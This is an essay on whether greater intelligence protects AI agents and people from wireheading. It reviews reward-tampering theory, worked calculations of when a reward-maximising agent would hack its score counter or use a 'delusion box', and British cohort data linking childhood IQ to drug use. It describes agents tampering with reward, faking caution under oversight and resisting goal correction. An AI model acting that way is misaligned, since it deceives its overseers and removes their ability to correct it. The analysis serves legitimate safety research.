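# Does higher intelligence protect agents against hijacking their own reward?

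## Wireheading, drug use and what intelligence tests measure

An agent wireheads when it triggers its own reward signal directly instead of achieving the outcomes that the signal should track. For example, a robot that earns points for a clean office could break into the computer that counts the points and enter a higher number. The idea goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s, and AI safety researchers now apply it to machines that learn from a numerical reward.

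Whether intelligence protects against wireheading matters because AI systems keep getting more capable. Several theorists argue that a sufficiently capable agent would understand that wireheading is a shortcut and decline it, in which case the problem shrinks as systems improve. If they are wrong, the problem grows, because a more capable agent can find more routes to its own reward machinery. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the answer affects how far developers can scale up reward-trained agents before they need another way to build them. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed safeguards in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity, although many people expected such machines to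 abstain.

Studies of human drug use are the closest thing to a large body of evidence on this question. Drugs act on the brain's reward circuits, and researchers in several countries have linked people's intelligence-test scores to their later drug use. How much this evidence can support depends on what counts as reward, intelligence and drug use.

### Reward and the ways around it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A standard agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of these rewards.

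Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. However, the agent receives only the output of a computer program that does the counting. The paper therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The two normally agree, but an agent that rewrote the program to count rocks as diamonds would raise its observed reward while the intended reward stayed the same or fell.

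Such a rewrite is an example of reward tampering, interference with the process that computes, stores or reports reward. Wireheading in an AI system is one form of tampering. An agent can also tamper by feeding false information to an intact reward function, or by steering the human feedback that trains the function.

Reward hacking, which includes wireheading, covers every way of scoring well without doing the intended task. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up and so makes messes on purpose. The robot has not tampered with the count of cleaned messes, which is accurate, but the designer chose a bad thing to count. The paper reserves the word wireheading for cases where the agent tampers with the measurement, such as a board-game player that alters the sensor recording the score. Africa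 and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, point out that the two problems need different remedies. A better choice of reward would stop the robot from making messes, but no choice of reward helps against an agent that controls the measurement, so the designer has to keep the measurement out of the agent's reach.

An agent does not need much intelligence to wirehead if it can easily tamper with its reward mechanism. Yampolskiy describes Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s that could revise its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule that emerged did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which raised its own rating. Lenat fixed this by separating the code for the reward function from the code Eurisko could modify.

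A short proof by Africa and Ting shows why an agent might wirehead whenever it can. They assume that each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and that a wireheading action is always available and always gives 1, while doing the intended task gives at most *r*, which is less than 1. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, where γ is also less than 1.

- Wireheading for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more.
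- One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is always positive.

So a reward-maximising agent, which chooses actions by the reward it expects to receive however that reward comes about, prefers the shortcut at every step. The proof assumes that the shortcut is available, and capability matters only because the agent must be able to find the shortcut and carry it out. For this kind of agent, more capability means more wireheading. An argument that capable agents will refuse to wirehead has to assume a different kind of agent or include costs that the proof leaves out.

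### From rats with electrodes to people with drugs

The original wireheads were the rats that Olds and Milner (1954) described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area...*. According to the memoir of James Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was sending brief electrical pulses through an electrode in a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last pulse. The word "wirehead" came later, from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in a 1969 story for people with such implants.

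*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed experiments in which rats could press a pedal to send current into their own brains. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. When the current reached a rewarding site, rats pressed the pedal at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the most effective sites they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get from one lever to another. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food endured for a meal.

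Olds plotted a 48-hour run in which one rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Later accounts are more extreme. In Yampolskiy's version, self-stimulation displaced all interest in food, water and sleep and led to an early death. Olds also found that how much the rats pressed depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed for as long as their bodies allowed. Some rats with electrodes farther forward seemed to have had enough after a while. One pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24.

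Surgeons have since placed electrodes in a few people, but drugs are the usual human comparison, and Yampolskiy calls them a "classic example". The comparison has a basis in how brains learn. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of animal and robot models of gambling, explains the central quantity, the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In its simplest form the rule is

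new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation),

where α sets the speed of learning. As the expectation catches up with the reward, the error falls to zero and learning stops. Cells that release the brain chemical dopamine appear to carry this error. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* cites recordings from monkeys that had learned that a cue predicts a reward. Their dopamine cells fired at the cue and no longer at the reward, and when the reward failed to come, firing dropped below its resting level.

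Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, however well the brain has predicted the dose. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* describes a leading hypothesis that the prediction error therefore stays positive every time a person takes the drug. The brain keeps learning that the drug was better than expected, and its response to anything associated with the drug climbs towards a maximum. This is close to wireheading, because the drug acts directly on the learning signal, even if nothing good has happened in the world.

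The analogy is loose in several places, though. Dopamine may have less to do with pleasure than early accounts assumed. *Addiction as Learned Behavior Patterns* describes Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's view that dopamine drives "wanting" a drug more than "liking" it, so a person can crave something that brings little enjoyment. That differs from an agent that takes a shortcut because it calculates that doing so will increase its reward. Also, nobody designed the human reward system for a task, so a drug user has not cheated a designer. Even if evolution shaped that system to favour survival and reproduction, people have no duty to pursue either.

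People also take drugs for reasons that have little to do with hijacking a reward signal. *Drugs, Brains, and Behavior*, a booklet from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, lists relief from anxiety or depression, pressure to perform at school or in sport, curiosity and social pressure alongside the wish to feel good. At the *special event on the presentation of the 2026 World Drug Report*, a research chief of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime said that men more often start because of peer pressure and sensation seeking, and women more often to treat their own pain or mental health problems. For some drugs, relief is the main motive. Of the 11.5 million American adults who misused prescription pain relievers in 2015, 63.4 per cent had last done so to relieve physical pain, according to *Why Do Adults Misuse Prescription Drugs?*.

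These motives complicate any link between drug use and intelligence. People with high test scores may take fewer drugs because they have less pain to treat or different friends, or more because they are more curious. Taking drugs for the high resembles wireheading more closely than drug use in general does, but few large data sets record why people take drugs.

### What an intelligence score is

An intelligence test is a set of reasoning problems, such as continuing number series, mentally rotating shapes and comparing word meanings. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and the overall score reflects that common tendency. Test-makers usually convert the score to an IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation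 of the average, between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130.

Nordic armies have often graded conscripts' intelligence in stanines (short for "standard nine"), a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. One stanine is about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. Roughly a fifth of conscripts score 5, while about 4 per cent score 1 and another 4 per cent score 9. The unit matters when comparing studies because the same effect looks smaller per stanine than per standard deviation. For example, a risk ratio of 0.9 per stanine becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per standard deviation.

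An IQ score measures a person's standing relative to other people. It has no natural zero, so someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. The tests do not directly measure self-control, patience or what a person cares about, even if these tend to accompany high scores. Capability in an AI system, meaning how well it performs across tasks, is a different quantity and has no population average to set its scale. We therefore cannot use a fall in risk between IQ 85 and IQ 115 to predict how risk will differ between two AI models.

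### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

Many of the human studies report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10 per cent of a comparison group try a drug, their odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. If a second group has an odds ratio of 2.25, its odds are 2.25 times as high, or 0.25. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. So 20 per cent of the second group try the drug, which is twice the comparison group's rate, not 2.25 times.

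The more common an outcome is, the more the odds ratio differs from the plain ratio of risks. With an odds ratio of 2.25, a baseline risk of 1 per cent becomes 2.2 per cent, so the two ratios are nearly equal. A baseline risk of 50 per cent becomes 69 per cent, which is less than one and a half times as high. Trying cannabis is common in many countries and a diagnosed drug disorder is rare, so the same odds ratio can describe quite different changes in risk.

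A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups develop an outcome, counting at each point in time only people who have not yet had it. This suits studies that follow people for decades while some die or emigrate. If 10 per cent of the comparison group have developed the outcome by the end, a constant hazard ratio of 2.25 means that about 21 per cent of the other group have developed it (1 − 0.9^2.25). For both measures, 1 means no difference and a figure below 1 means a lower risk.

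### Trying the shortcut and losing control of it

Substance use means having taken a drug at all, or at some frequency, while substance use disorder means harmful use that a person has trouble controlling. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 lists eleven signs of the disorder, including craving and failed attempts to cut down. Two signs within a year are enough for a diagnosis, and six make the disorder severe, the level that NIDA equates with addiction.

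Most people who use drugs do not have a drug use disorder. UNODC's *Drug use & health consequences* puts past-year drug use at about 6 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in 2024, and drug use disorders at 1.2 per cent, or one for every five users. The proportion varies a good deal between countries and ways of counting. SAMHSA, the US federal agency for substance use and mental health, reports in its *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) that 69.8 million people in the United States used illicit drugs in 2025 and 26.0 million had a drug use disorder, more than one for every three users.

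Studies of people therefore need to distinguish who tries drugs from who becomes addicted. NIDA describes the initial decision to take a drug as typically voluntary and treats impaired self-control as the hallmark of addiction. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* warns that writers on drug use often confuse the causes of first use with the causes of long-term use.

The share of a population with a drug use disorder is roughly the share who use drugs multiplied by the share of users who lose control. With the UNODC figures, that is 6 per cent × 20 per cent = 1.2 per cent. If the members of a group were twice as likely to use drugs, but the users among them were half as likely to lose control, the result would be 12 per cent × 10 per cent, again 1.2 per cent. A researcher who counted only disorders would see no difference between this group and everyone else, while one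 who counted only use would think the group was at double the risk.

The same distinction applies to machines. An AI system may try to access its own scoring code once and then return to its task, or the reward it gains by doing so may reshape its later behaviour. Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent which had found an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop". They also observed that a person would probably enjoy an addictive substance after starting to take it, yet still not want to be an addict. A test of whether intelligence protects an agent therefore has to specify whether it examines the agent's choice about starting or its behaviour afterwards.

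## The argument that a capable agent would refuse

Africa and Ting's proof covers an agent that wants reward. Theorists who expect a capable agent to refuse the shortcut are thinking of an agent that wants something in the world, such as won chess games, and keeps a score only to track its progress. This kind of agent, called a present-goal agent, judges every option, including changes to itself, by the goals it has now.

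### The chess machine and the pill

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. Yampolskiy quotes his main example, a machine whose goal is to win as many chess games as it can over its future. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory, so it could wirehead by raising the count without playing. Before acting, however, it uses a model of the world that includes itself to predict what would happen. It predicts that it would spend its time raising the counter and win fewer games. Since this would defeat its goal, the machine rejects the change and works to prevent it.

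Omohundro said this holds only if the machine's model represents chess games and winning correctly. A machine that took "winning" to mean "the count goes up" would have no reason to avoid raising the count directly.

Daniel Dewey made a similar argument in 2011 about an "observation-utility maximizer", an agent that assigns a utility (a number for how good an outcome is) to each possible history of its actions and observations. This agent could rewrite its utility function so that everything scored highly. But it would judge that change by its current function, according to which the change achieves little. Dewey thought the same reasoning would stop the agent from tampering with its sensors. The tampering would appear in the agent's history, and a properly designed utility function would then give no weight to the sensors' readings. This depends heavily on the design, because the designer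 has to foresee what tampering looks like.

In the best-known version of this argument, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want people killed, and he can predict that the pill would make him more likely to kill, so he refuses it. Yudkowsky concluded that rational agents will ordinarily modify themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences.

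Bill Hibbard extended the argument to drugs. In a 2011 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that people define their goals in terms of an external reality, and that when they understand that some drugs powerfully alter how they evaluate those goals, "most of them avoid those drugs". In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife and can foresee that he would stop valuing them.

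This makes the argument a claim about people, which can be tested with data. The claim is fairly narrow, though, because it concerns only drugs that people know will change what they care about, which fits methamphetamine much better than an occasional joint. It also applies only to people who foresee the change and have something to lose by it, such as a marriage. Intelligence might help people foresee the change, but it does not give them something to lose.

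### Agents that fool their own senses

An agent can keep its goals and still cheat by changing what it sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to turn any observation into any other. They asked which kinds of ideally intelligent agent would use it.

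The reward-maximising agent does, because its reward is part of what it observes. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work if the box exists. If the box exists, the agent can set its reward to 1, the maximum.

- Using the box is worth at least P × 1.
- Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. This generously assumes that honest work earns full reward in any world without a box.
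- The first figure is larger once P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may not use the box until it is 91 per cent sure. An agent that is good at its job therefore needs to be more certain, but Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make it sure enough.

More surprisingly, an agent with a goal also used the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets its utility from reaching a goal, and the utility halves with every step it takes. If reaching the goal would take ten steps and the box could display the same success in three, the box is worth using once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8 per cent. This is because Ring and Orseau defined the goal in terms of observations, so a convincing picture of success counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent also used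 the box, to make its observations predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent had no lasting use for the box, because seeing what it had programmed the box to show taught it nothing about the world outside.

Ring and Orseau compared the reward-maximising agent with a human drug user, but noted that the agent can fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about everything else, so it can still reason and plan. If its environment can also alter its code, the agent comes to behave like one whose only aim is to survive, because it must stay intact to keep collecting reward. It would therefore protect itself, unlike a rat that presses a lever until it collapses.

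Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to keep an agent from hijacking its own reward. The agent first learns a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of the modelled world. He illustrated this with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, so a device that showed him happy dogs would have been of no use to him.

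In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent watches a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent keeps watching because it needs accurate information, but Hibbard acknowledged that this reason disappears in a fully predictable world once the agent has learned how that world works. He also described his results as examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

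### A theorem and its counterexample

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast into two formulas. Let *a* be an action and *s* a state of the world that might follow, including the state of the agent's sensors. B(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *s* if it does *a*, and B(*r* | *s*) is the probability it gives to receiving reward *r* in that state. The symbol Σ means adding up over all the possibilities. A reward-maximising agent picks the action with the highest value of

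V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × B(*r* | *s*) × *r*,

while an agent with a utility function *u* picks the action with the highest value of

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*).

Reward does not appear in the second formula, so it may seem that a utility agent has no reason to interfere with its reward. The theorem gives the condition under which this is true. Split the state *s* into *w*, everything outside the reward sensor, and *d*, the distortion that the sensor applies to the true reward. An honest sensor leaves the number unchanged, and a hijacked one might turn every number into 1. If the utility depends only on *w*, then the agent's value for an action reduces to

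V(*a*) = Σ B(*w* | *a*) × *u*(*w*).

The distortion has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by creating one. The three-line proof adds up the probabilities of all the distortions that could accompany each *w*.

The counterexample is a utility function that fails the condition, *u*(*w*, *d*) = *d*(*u*′(*w*)), where *u*′ is an ordinary score for the world. An agent with this function values the score after the sensor has distorted it. If it installs a distortion that turns every number into 1, it gets the maximum utility whatever happens outside. It is a utility agent by definition and chooses by its present goal, but it still wireheads because that goal is to have a high reading. Having goals is therefore not enough to keep an agent from wireheading, since the goals must also be about the world rather than the sensor's reading.

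Small distortions need not cause large losses. Everitt and Hutter also showed that if a distortion can change the utility of any state by at most ε, it changes the value of each action by at most ε. The agent would therefore give up at most 2ε of real value for the sake of a distortion.

An agent that is still learning its goal can also cheat by manipulating the evidence about what that goal is, even while it still cares about the true goal. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent treats its reward as evidence of whether it should win or lose. It starts with probability 2/3 that winning is good and 1/3 that losing is good. It can move to a neutral position, worth 0 in either case, or lose the game, which by its current beliefs is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But if the agent loses and also forces its sensor to read 1, it takes that reading as evidence that losing was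 the goal all along, and the plan scores 1.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take only actions for which the reward it expects to observe matches the reward its beliefs about the goal predict. They tested the rule in a simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. A reward-maximising agent always went to a state where the distorted reward was 3, the maximum. With most settings, the agent restricted by the rule could choose only states that did not distort the reward. The rule was built into the agent, so the agent did not have to be intelligent enough to discover it.

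### What foresight adds

A more intelligent agent is plausibly better at foreseeing the effects of changing itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out how much this foresight helps by comparing three agents that can rewrite their own goals at any time.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the maximum value of 1, because no other plan can score higher at any step. In one thought experiment, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make its utility always equal 1. After that, it only needs to stop anyone from changing its utility back.

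An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goals but plans as if changing its own code won't change how it acts later. It therefore can't tell a harmless rewrite from a disastrous one, and may damage itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also judges the future by its present goals, but it correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would behave. There is a proof that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If it starts with the best policy for its original goals, every policy it later adopts is also best by those goals in every situation it actually reaches. Hibbard had already proved that refusing to self-modify is one of the best policies open to such an agent. The newer proof covers all of its best policies, so the result no longer depends on how the agent chooses between equally good ones.

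An ignorant agent lacks the foresight of a realistic one, so greater intelligence could well help it. The hedonistic agent has a different problem, which is that it judges the future by the goals it will have then instead of its current ones. The paper's result for this agent still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its new goals will change its behaviour. More foresight would only show it more clearly how much utility it could collect. The argument from capability is therefore incomplete, because greater intelligence may make an ignorant agent realistic, but nothing in the mathematics implies that it would do the same for a hedonistic one.

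The theorem also leaves one form of wireheading possible, because it covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote to that 2016 paper that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins. Whether it does depends on whether its goal is to win at chess or to receive reports of wins.

Refusal also has drawbacks. An agent that protects its goals will also protect bad goals, and will resist designers who want to correct a mistake. It may even remove its own ability to learn better goals.

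### Ten diamonds or a thousand points

A simplified version of the diamond-collecting world from the previous section shows how capability affects the two main types of agent. Either type can work honestly or tamper with the program that counts diamonds.

| | Counter reads | Diamonds delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10 |
| Tampering that succeeds | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tampering that fails | 0 | 0 |

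A present-goal agent that wants diamonds compares 10 with 0 and works honestly. It does not matter how easy the tampering is.

A reward-maximising agent compares the points it expects the counter to show. If its chance of tampering successfully is *p*, it expects 1,000 × *p* points from trying and 10 from working, so it tampers once *p* exceeds 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. An agent with a 0.5 per cent chance works honestly and seems trustworthy. If a little more skill at breaking into programs raises its chance above 1 per cent, it tampers, even though what it wants hasn't changed.

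Greater skill makes the present-goal agent less likely to tamper. Suppose this agent is confused and gives probability *q* to changing the counter really creating 1,000 diamonds. It expects 1,000 × *q* diamonds from tampering, so it will tamper if *q* exceeds 1 per cent. As it understands the world better, *q* falls below that threshold and it stops. The reward-maximising agent has the same threshold, but greater skill pushes that agent above it.

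A more capable agent may be better at honest work as well as at tampering. If it can collect 100 diamonds instead of 10, the reward-maximising agent will tamper only if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of success. Whether it becomes more inclined to tamper as it improves depends on which skill grows faster.

Punishment matters too. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 points if an attempt fails, because its overseers notice. It then tampers only if 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) exceeds 10, which requires *p* to be above 50.5 per cent. A reward-maximising agent of middling ability would refuse the shortcut, and an observer could easily mistake its caution for loyalty to the task. The observer therefore learns little from a single refusal about which type of agent made it. Varying the chance of getting caught and seeing whether the agent still refuses would be more informative.

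### What training produces

The agents discussed so far have explicitly written goals. Developers build most current AI systems differently, by training a large neural network until it behaves as they want. The result is a learned policy, a pattern of behaviour that may or may not aim at reward.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent usually will not seek reward. Turner described reward as a chisel that shapes the agent's policy. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing just before, which is probably something about recognising and picking up rubbish. Suppose the robot later learns about the button and is able to press it. Training has strengthened its habits about rubbish and not thoughts about the button, so it has no particular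 reason to want the button pressed.

Turner used the example of cocaine to explain why theorems about reinforcement learning do not refute his argument. Some algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. If people learned like that, he wrote, and cocaine on the other side of the world gave enough reward, they would all eventually travel there to take it. They do not, because the theorems require the learner to try everything often enough, and no one in the real world does. A person who has never taken cocaine has never had cocaine-seeking reinforced. Likewise, an AI system that has never tampered with its reward would not have had tampering reinforced.

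Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He expected that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to outscore one of trying to do the task. Training favours policies that score well, so over time it should select the reward-seeking one. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, including ones that plan ahead using a model that predicts reward. Turner later added a note restricting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without such a model. These methods are important because developers have used them to train many language models, but the restriction makes the claim much less general than the essay's title.

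Turner and Christiano disagree about the effect of greater capability. Turner argues that a policy that cares about rubbish could become very capable and still care about rubbish. Christiano argues that capability makes reward-seeking effective, because a system must understand how its trainers score it before it can aim at the score. His argument is hard to dismiss if doing the task often fails to get the highest score during training. If doing the task always gets the highest score, a policy that seeks reward and a policy that does the task score the same, so training doesn't favor either.

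Turner's argument also depends on what the policy happens to try. If a policy tampers with its reward by accident or out of curiosity, it receives a high reward, and training strengthens whatever led to the tampering, even if the policy wasn't seeking reward beforehand. A more capable policy might find more ways to tamper, but it might also foresee how the reward would change it and avoid tampering, just as Gandhi refuses the pill. Only tests on trained systems can show which effect is larger.

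### Yampolskiy's objections

Yampolskiy found the arguments for refusal too optimistic. His first objection is that nobody can predict the consequences of a change perfectly. A real agent would have to analyse the pill to learn what it does, which Gandhi is assumed to know already. An agent that judged changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, which would be superhuman, would still get one decision in a hundred wrong. A superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions a second, so Yampolskiy expects it to "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

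The arithmetic is right if the errors are independent. The chance of making *n* decisions without a mistake is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 100 decisions and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. But errors of judgement usually have common causes. If all the agent's mistakes came from a single false belief about its own workings, and it had a 1 per cent chance of holding that belief, it would have a 99 per cent chance of never making the mistake, however many decisions it faced. With ten such independent sources of error, the chance would be about 90 per cent. The risk therefore depends on the number of independent ways to be wrong, which is probably far smaller than the number of decisions.

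Yampolskiy also treats every decision as one about self-modification and every error as an unsafe change. Most of a machine's decisions would have nothing to do with its reward function, and some errors would be refusals of useful upgrades. An agent also doesn't have to take a pill that it cannot analyse. Hibbard argued in his 2013 note that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, it could shoot itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

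Part of the objection still holds. A self-improving agent cannot refuse every change whose effects are uncertain, or it would stop improving. One bad change to its goals could be permanent, because the agent would then defend the new goals. To have a 50% chance of avoiding such a mistake across a million independent opportunities to make one, it would need an error rate of about 0.7 per million. The theorem about realistic agents does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. The paper that proves the theorem lists relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

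In his second objection, Yampolskiy suggests that an intelligent agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall goal is to fulfil goals, whatever they are. It could then swap its difficult goal for an easy one.

A present-goal agent would have no reason to make this swap. It can understand that its designers built it to pursue goals and still see that swapping diamonds for something easier would leave it with no diamonds. Similarly, parents who learn that evolution shaped their love to spread genes do not usually start to care about genes instead of their children. The swap appeals only to an agent that already wants its goals to be satisfied, whatever they are, and that is the hedonistic agent. The objection therefore does not show a flaw in the present-goal agent's reasoning, but it does raise a fair doubt about whether anyone can be sure of building such an agent.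 The doubt is serious for a learned policy, because nobody wrote down its goals.

The third objection Yampolskiy considers is that some people take drugs, even though intelligent agents are supposed to avoid wireheading. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and acquire their goals more or less arbitrarily, so a person without a real goal has no reason to prefer anything else to wireheading. He cites Kanazawa and Hellberg's finding that smarter people are more likely to experiment with drugs as support, because he expects a more intelligent agent without a fixed goal to explore more. On this account, commitment protects people from wireheading. Someone with a cause they would not give up for anything is "essentially wirehead proof", and people often cut down on drugs when they have a child to look after.

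The finding only partly supports this argument, because it concerns who tries drugs, not who loses control of their use. Yampolskiy also says that children and teenagers are more likely to wirehead because they have not fully developed intellectually. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence increases the risk, unless intelligence makes people more likely to try drugs but less likely to keep using them. His point about commitment is more persuasive, and it agrees with the theory. In Hibbard's account of methamphetamine, too, foresight protects only a person who has something to lose.

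### What human data can test

If people resembled present-goal agents, those who best understood a drug's effects would be the most likely to avoid it, provided they had goals the drug would damage. The link between intelligence and avoidance should then be stronger for drugs with a reputation for taking over people's lives than for drugs that most users take occasionally without much harm. Large studies that distinguish between drugs can look for this pattern.

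The theory predicts that intelligence protects an agent only before its goals change. If Gandhi had somehow taken the pill, he would plan murders competently and refuse the antidote. Similarly, if a drug replaced a person's goals, intelligence would make that person better at obtaining it. But many addicted people want to stop and cannot, so the drug has not simply replaced their goals. None of the theorems describes an agent in conflict with itself, so the theory does not predict whether intelligence protects people from addiction. Data on who develops a disorder can provide evidence about this.

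Human data are a poor test of the claim about reward-maximising agents. In the diamond example, capability matters because the agent has to be skilled enough to tamper. A reward-maximising AI system may lack that skill, but nearly everyone can swallow a pill or smoke a joint, whatever their IQ. Lower drug use among intelligent people also would not show that they care about more than reward. They may expect to lose more reward later, through illness or a lost career, and a reward-maximising agent would take those losses into account too.

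The learned policy is the closest match to a person. Reward shapes people's habits, nobody wrote down their goals, and most have never tried heroin and do not crave it. Comparing who tries a drug with who becomes addicted can therefore show whether intelligence has different effects before and after the reward begins to reshape behaviour. Turner and Christiano disagree about whether training will teach an AI system to aim at reward in the first place. The comparison cannot show who is right, because no one trained people against a scoring system that they could study and exploit.

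"Intelligence" may also mean different things in people and machines. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discuss a suggestion by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They reply that machine intelligence "has little to do with IQ", or with the human minds and social systems that might explain such a pattern. They use "machine intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, whatever those are, in many environments. The same reply applies to drug addiction. If intelligent people avoid addiction because they have better jobs, more careful friends or parents who warned them, the pattern will not carry over to a machine that has none of these. It could carry over only if the protection comes from reasoning about consequences, and then only to a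 machine with a goal that its own reward signal cannot satisfy.

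## Cohort studies of who tries drugs

If people who understand a drug's effects tend to avoid it, as Hibbard supposed, intelligent people should be less likely to try drugs. Cohort studies can check this because they follow the same people for years, often from birth. Researchers can test children's intelligence before most of the children come across drugs, then see who later takes them. In most of these studies, the children with higher scores were more likely to try illegal drugs.

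### Two British birth cohorts

White and Batty (2011), in *Intelligence across childhood in relation to illegal drug use in adulthood*, analysed about 7,900 members of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which enrolled them at birth. These were nearly 70 per cent of the members with childhood IQ scores. Brauser (2011), in *Children With High IQ at Increased Risk for Later Drug Use*, lists the tests. At five, the children copied designs, drew a human figure and took a picture vocabulary test, and at ten they took a version of the British Ability Scales, a general intelligence test. At 16 they reported whether they had ever used various drugs, and at 30 what they had used in the past year.

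White, Gale and Batty (2012), in *Intelligence quotient in childhood and the risk of illegal drug use*, studied 6,713 people born in 1958 who took an IQ test at 11 and reported at 42 which drugs they had ever used.

The table gives odds ratios from both studies. The 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Cohort and comparison | Sex | Drug | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
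|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, top third of IQ at 5 against bottom third | Women | Cannabis | 2.25 | 1.71–2.97 |
| | Women | Cocaine | 2.35 | 1.41–3.92 |
| | Men | Amphetamines | 1.46 | 1.03–2.06 |
| | Men | Ecstasy | 1.65 | 1.15–2.36 |
| | Men | Several drugs | 1.57 | 1.09–2.26 |
| 1958, per 15 IQ points at 11 | Women | Cannabis | 1.30 | 1.16–1.45 |
| | Women | Cocaine | 1.66 | 1.21–2.27 |
| | Women | Amphetamines | 1.50 | 1.22–1.83 |
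| | Women | Amyl nitrate | 1.79 | 1.30–2.46 |
| | Women | Magic mushrooms | 1.52 | 1.18–1.98 |

In every row, the people with higher childhood IQs were more likely to use the drug. The abstract of the 1970 study labels its ratios "bottom vs top tertile", which can wrongly suggest that the low scorers used more. White writes in *Do smarter children avoid drug use later in life?*, a summary for the UK Data Service, that higher childhood IQ went with more drug use in adulthood.

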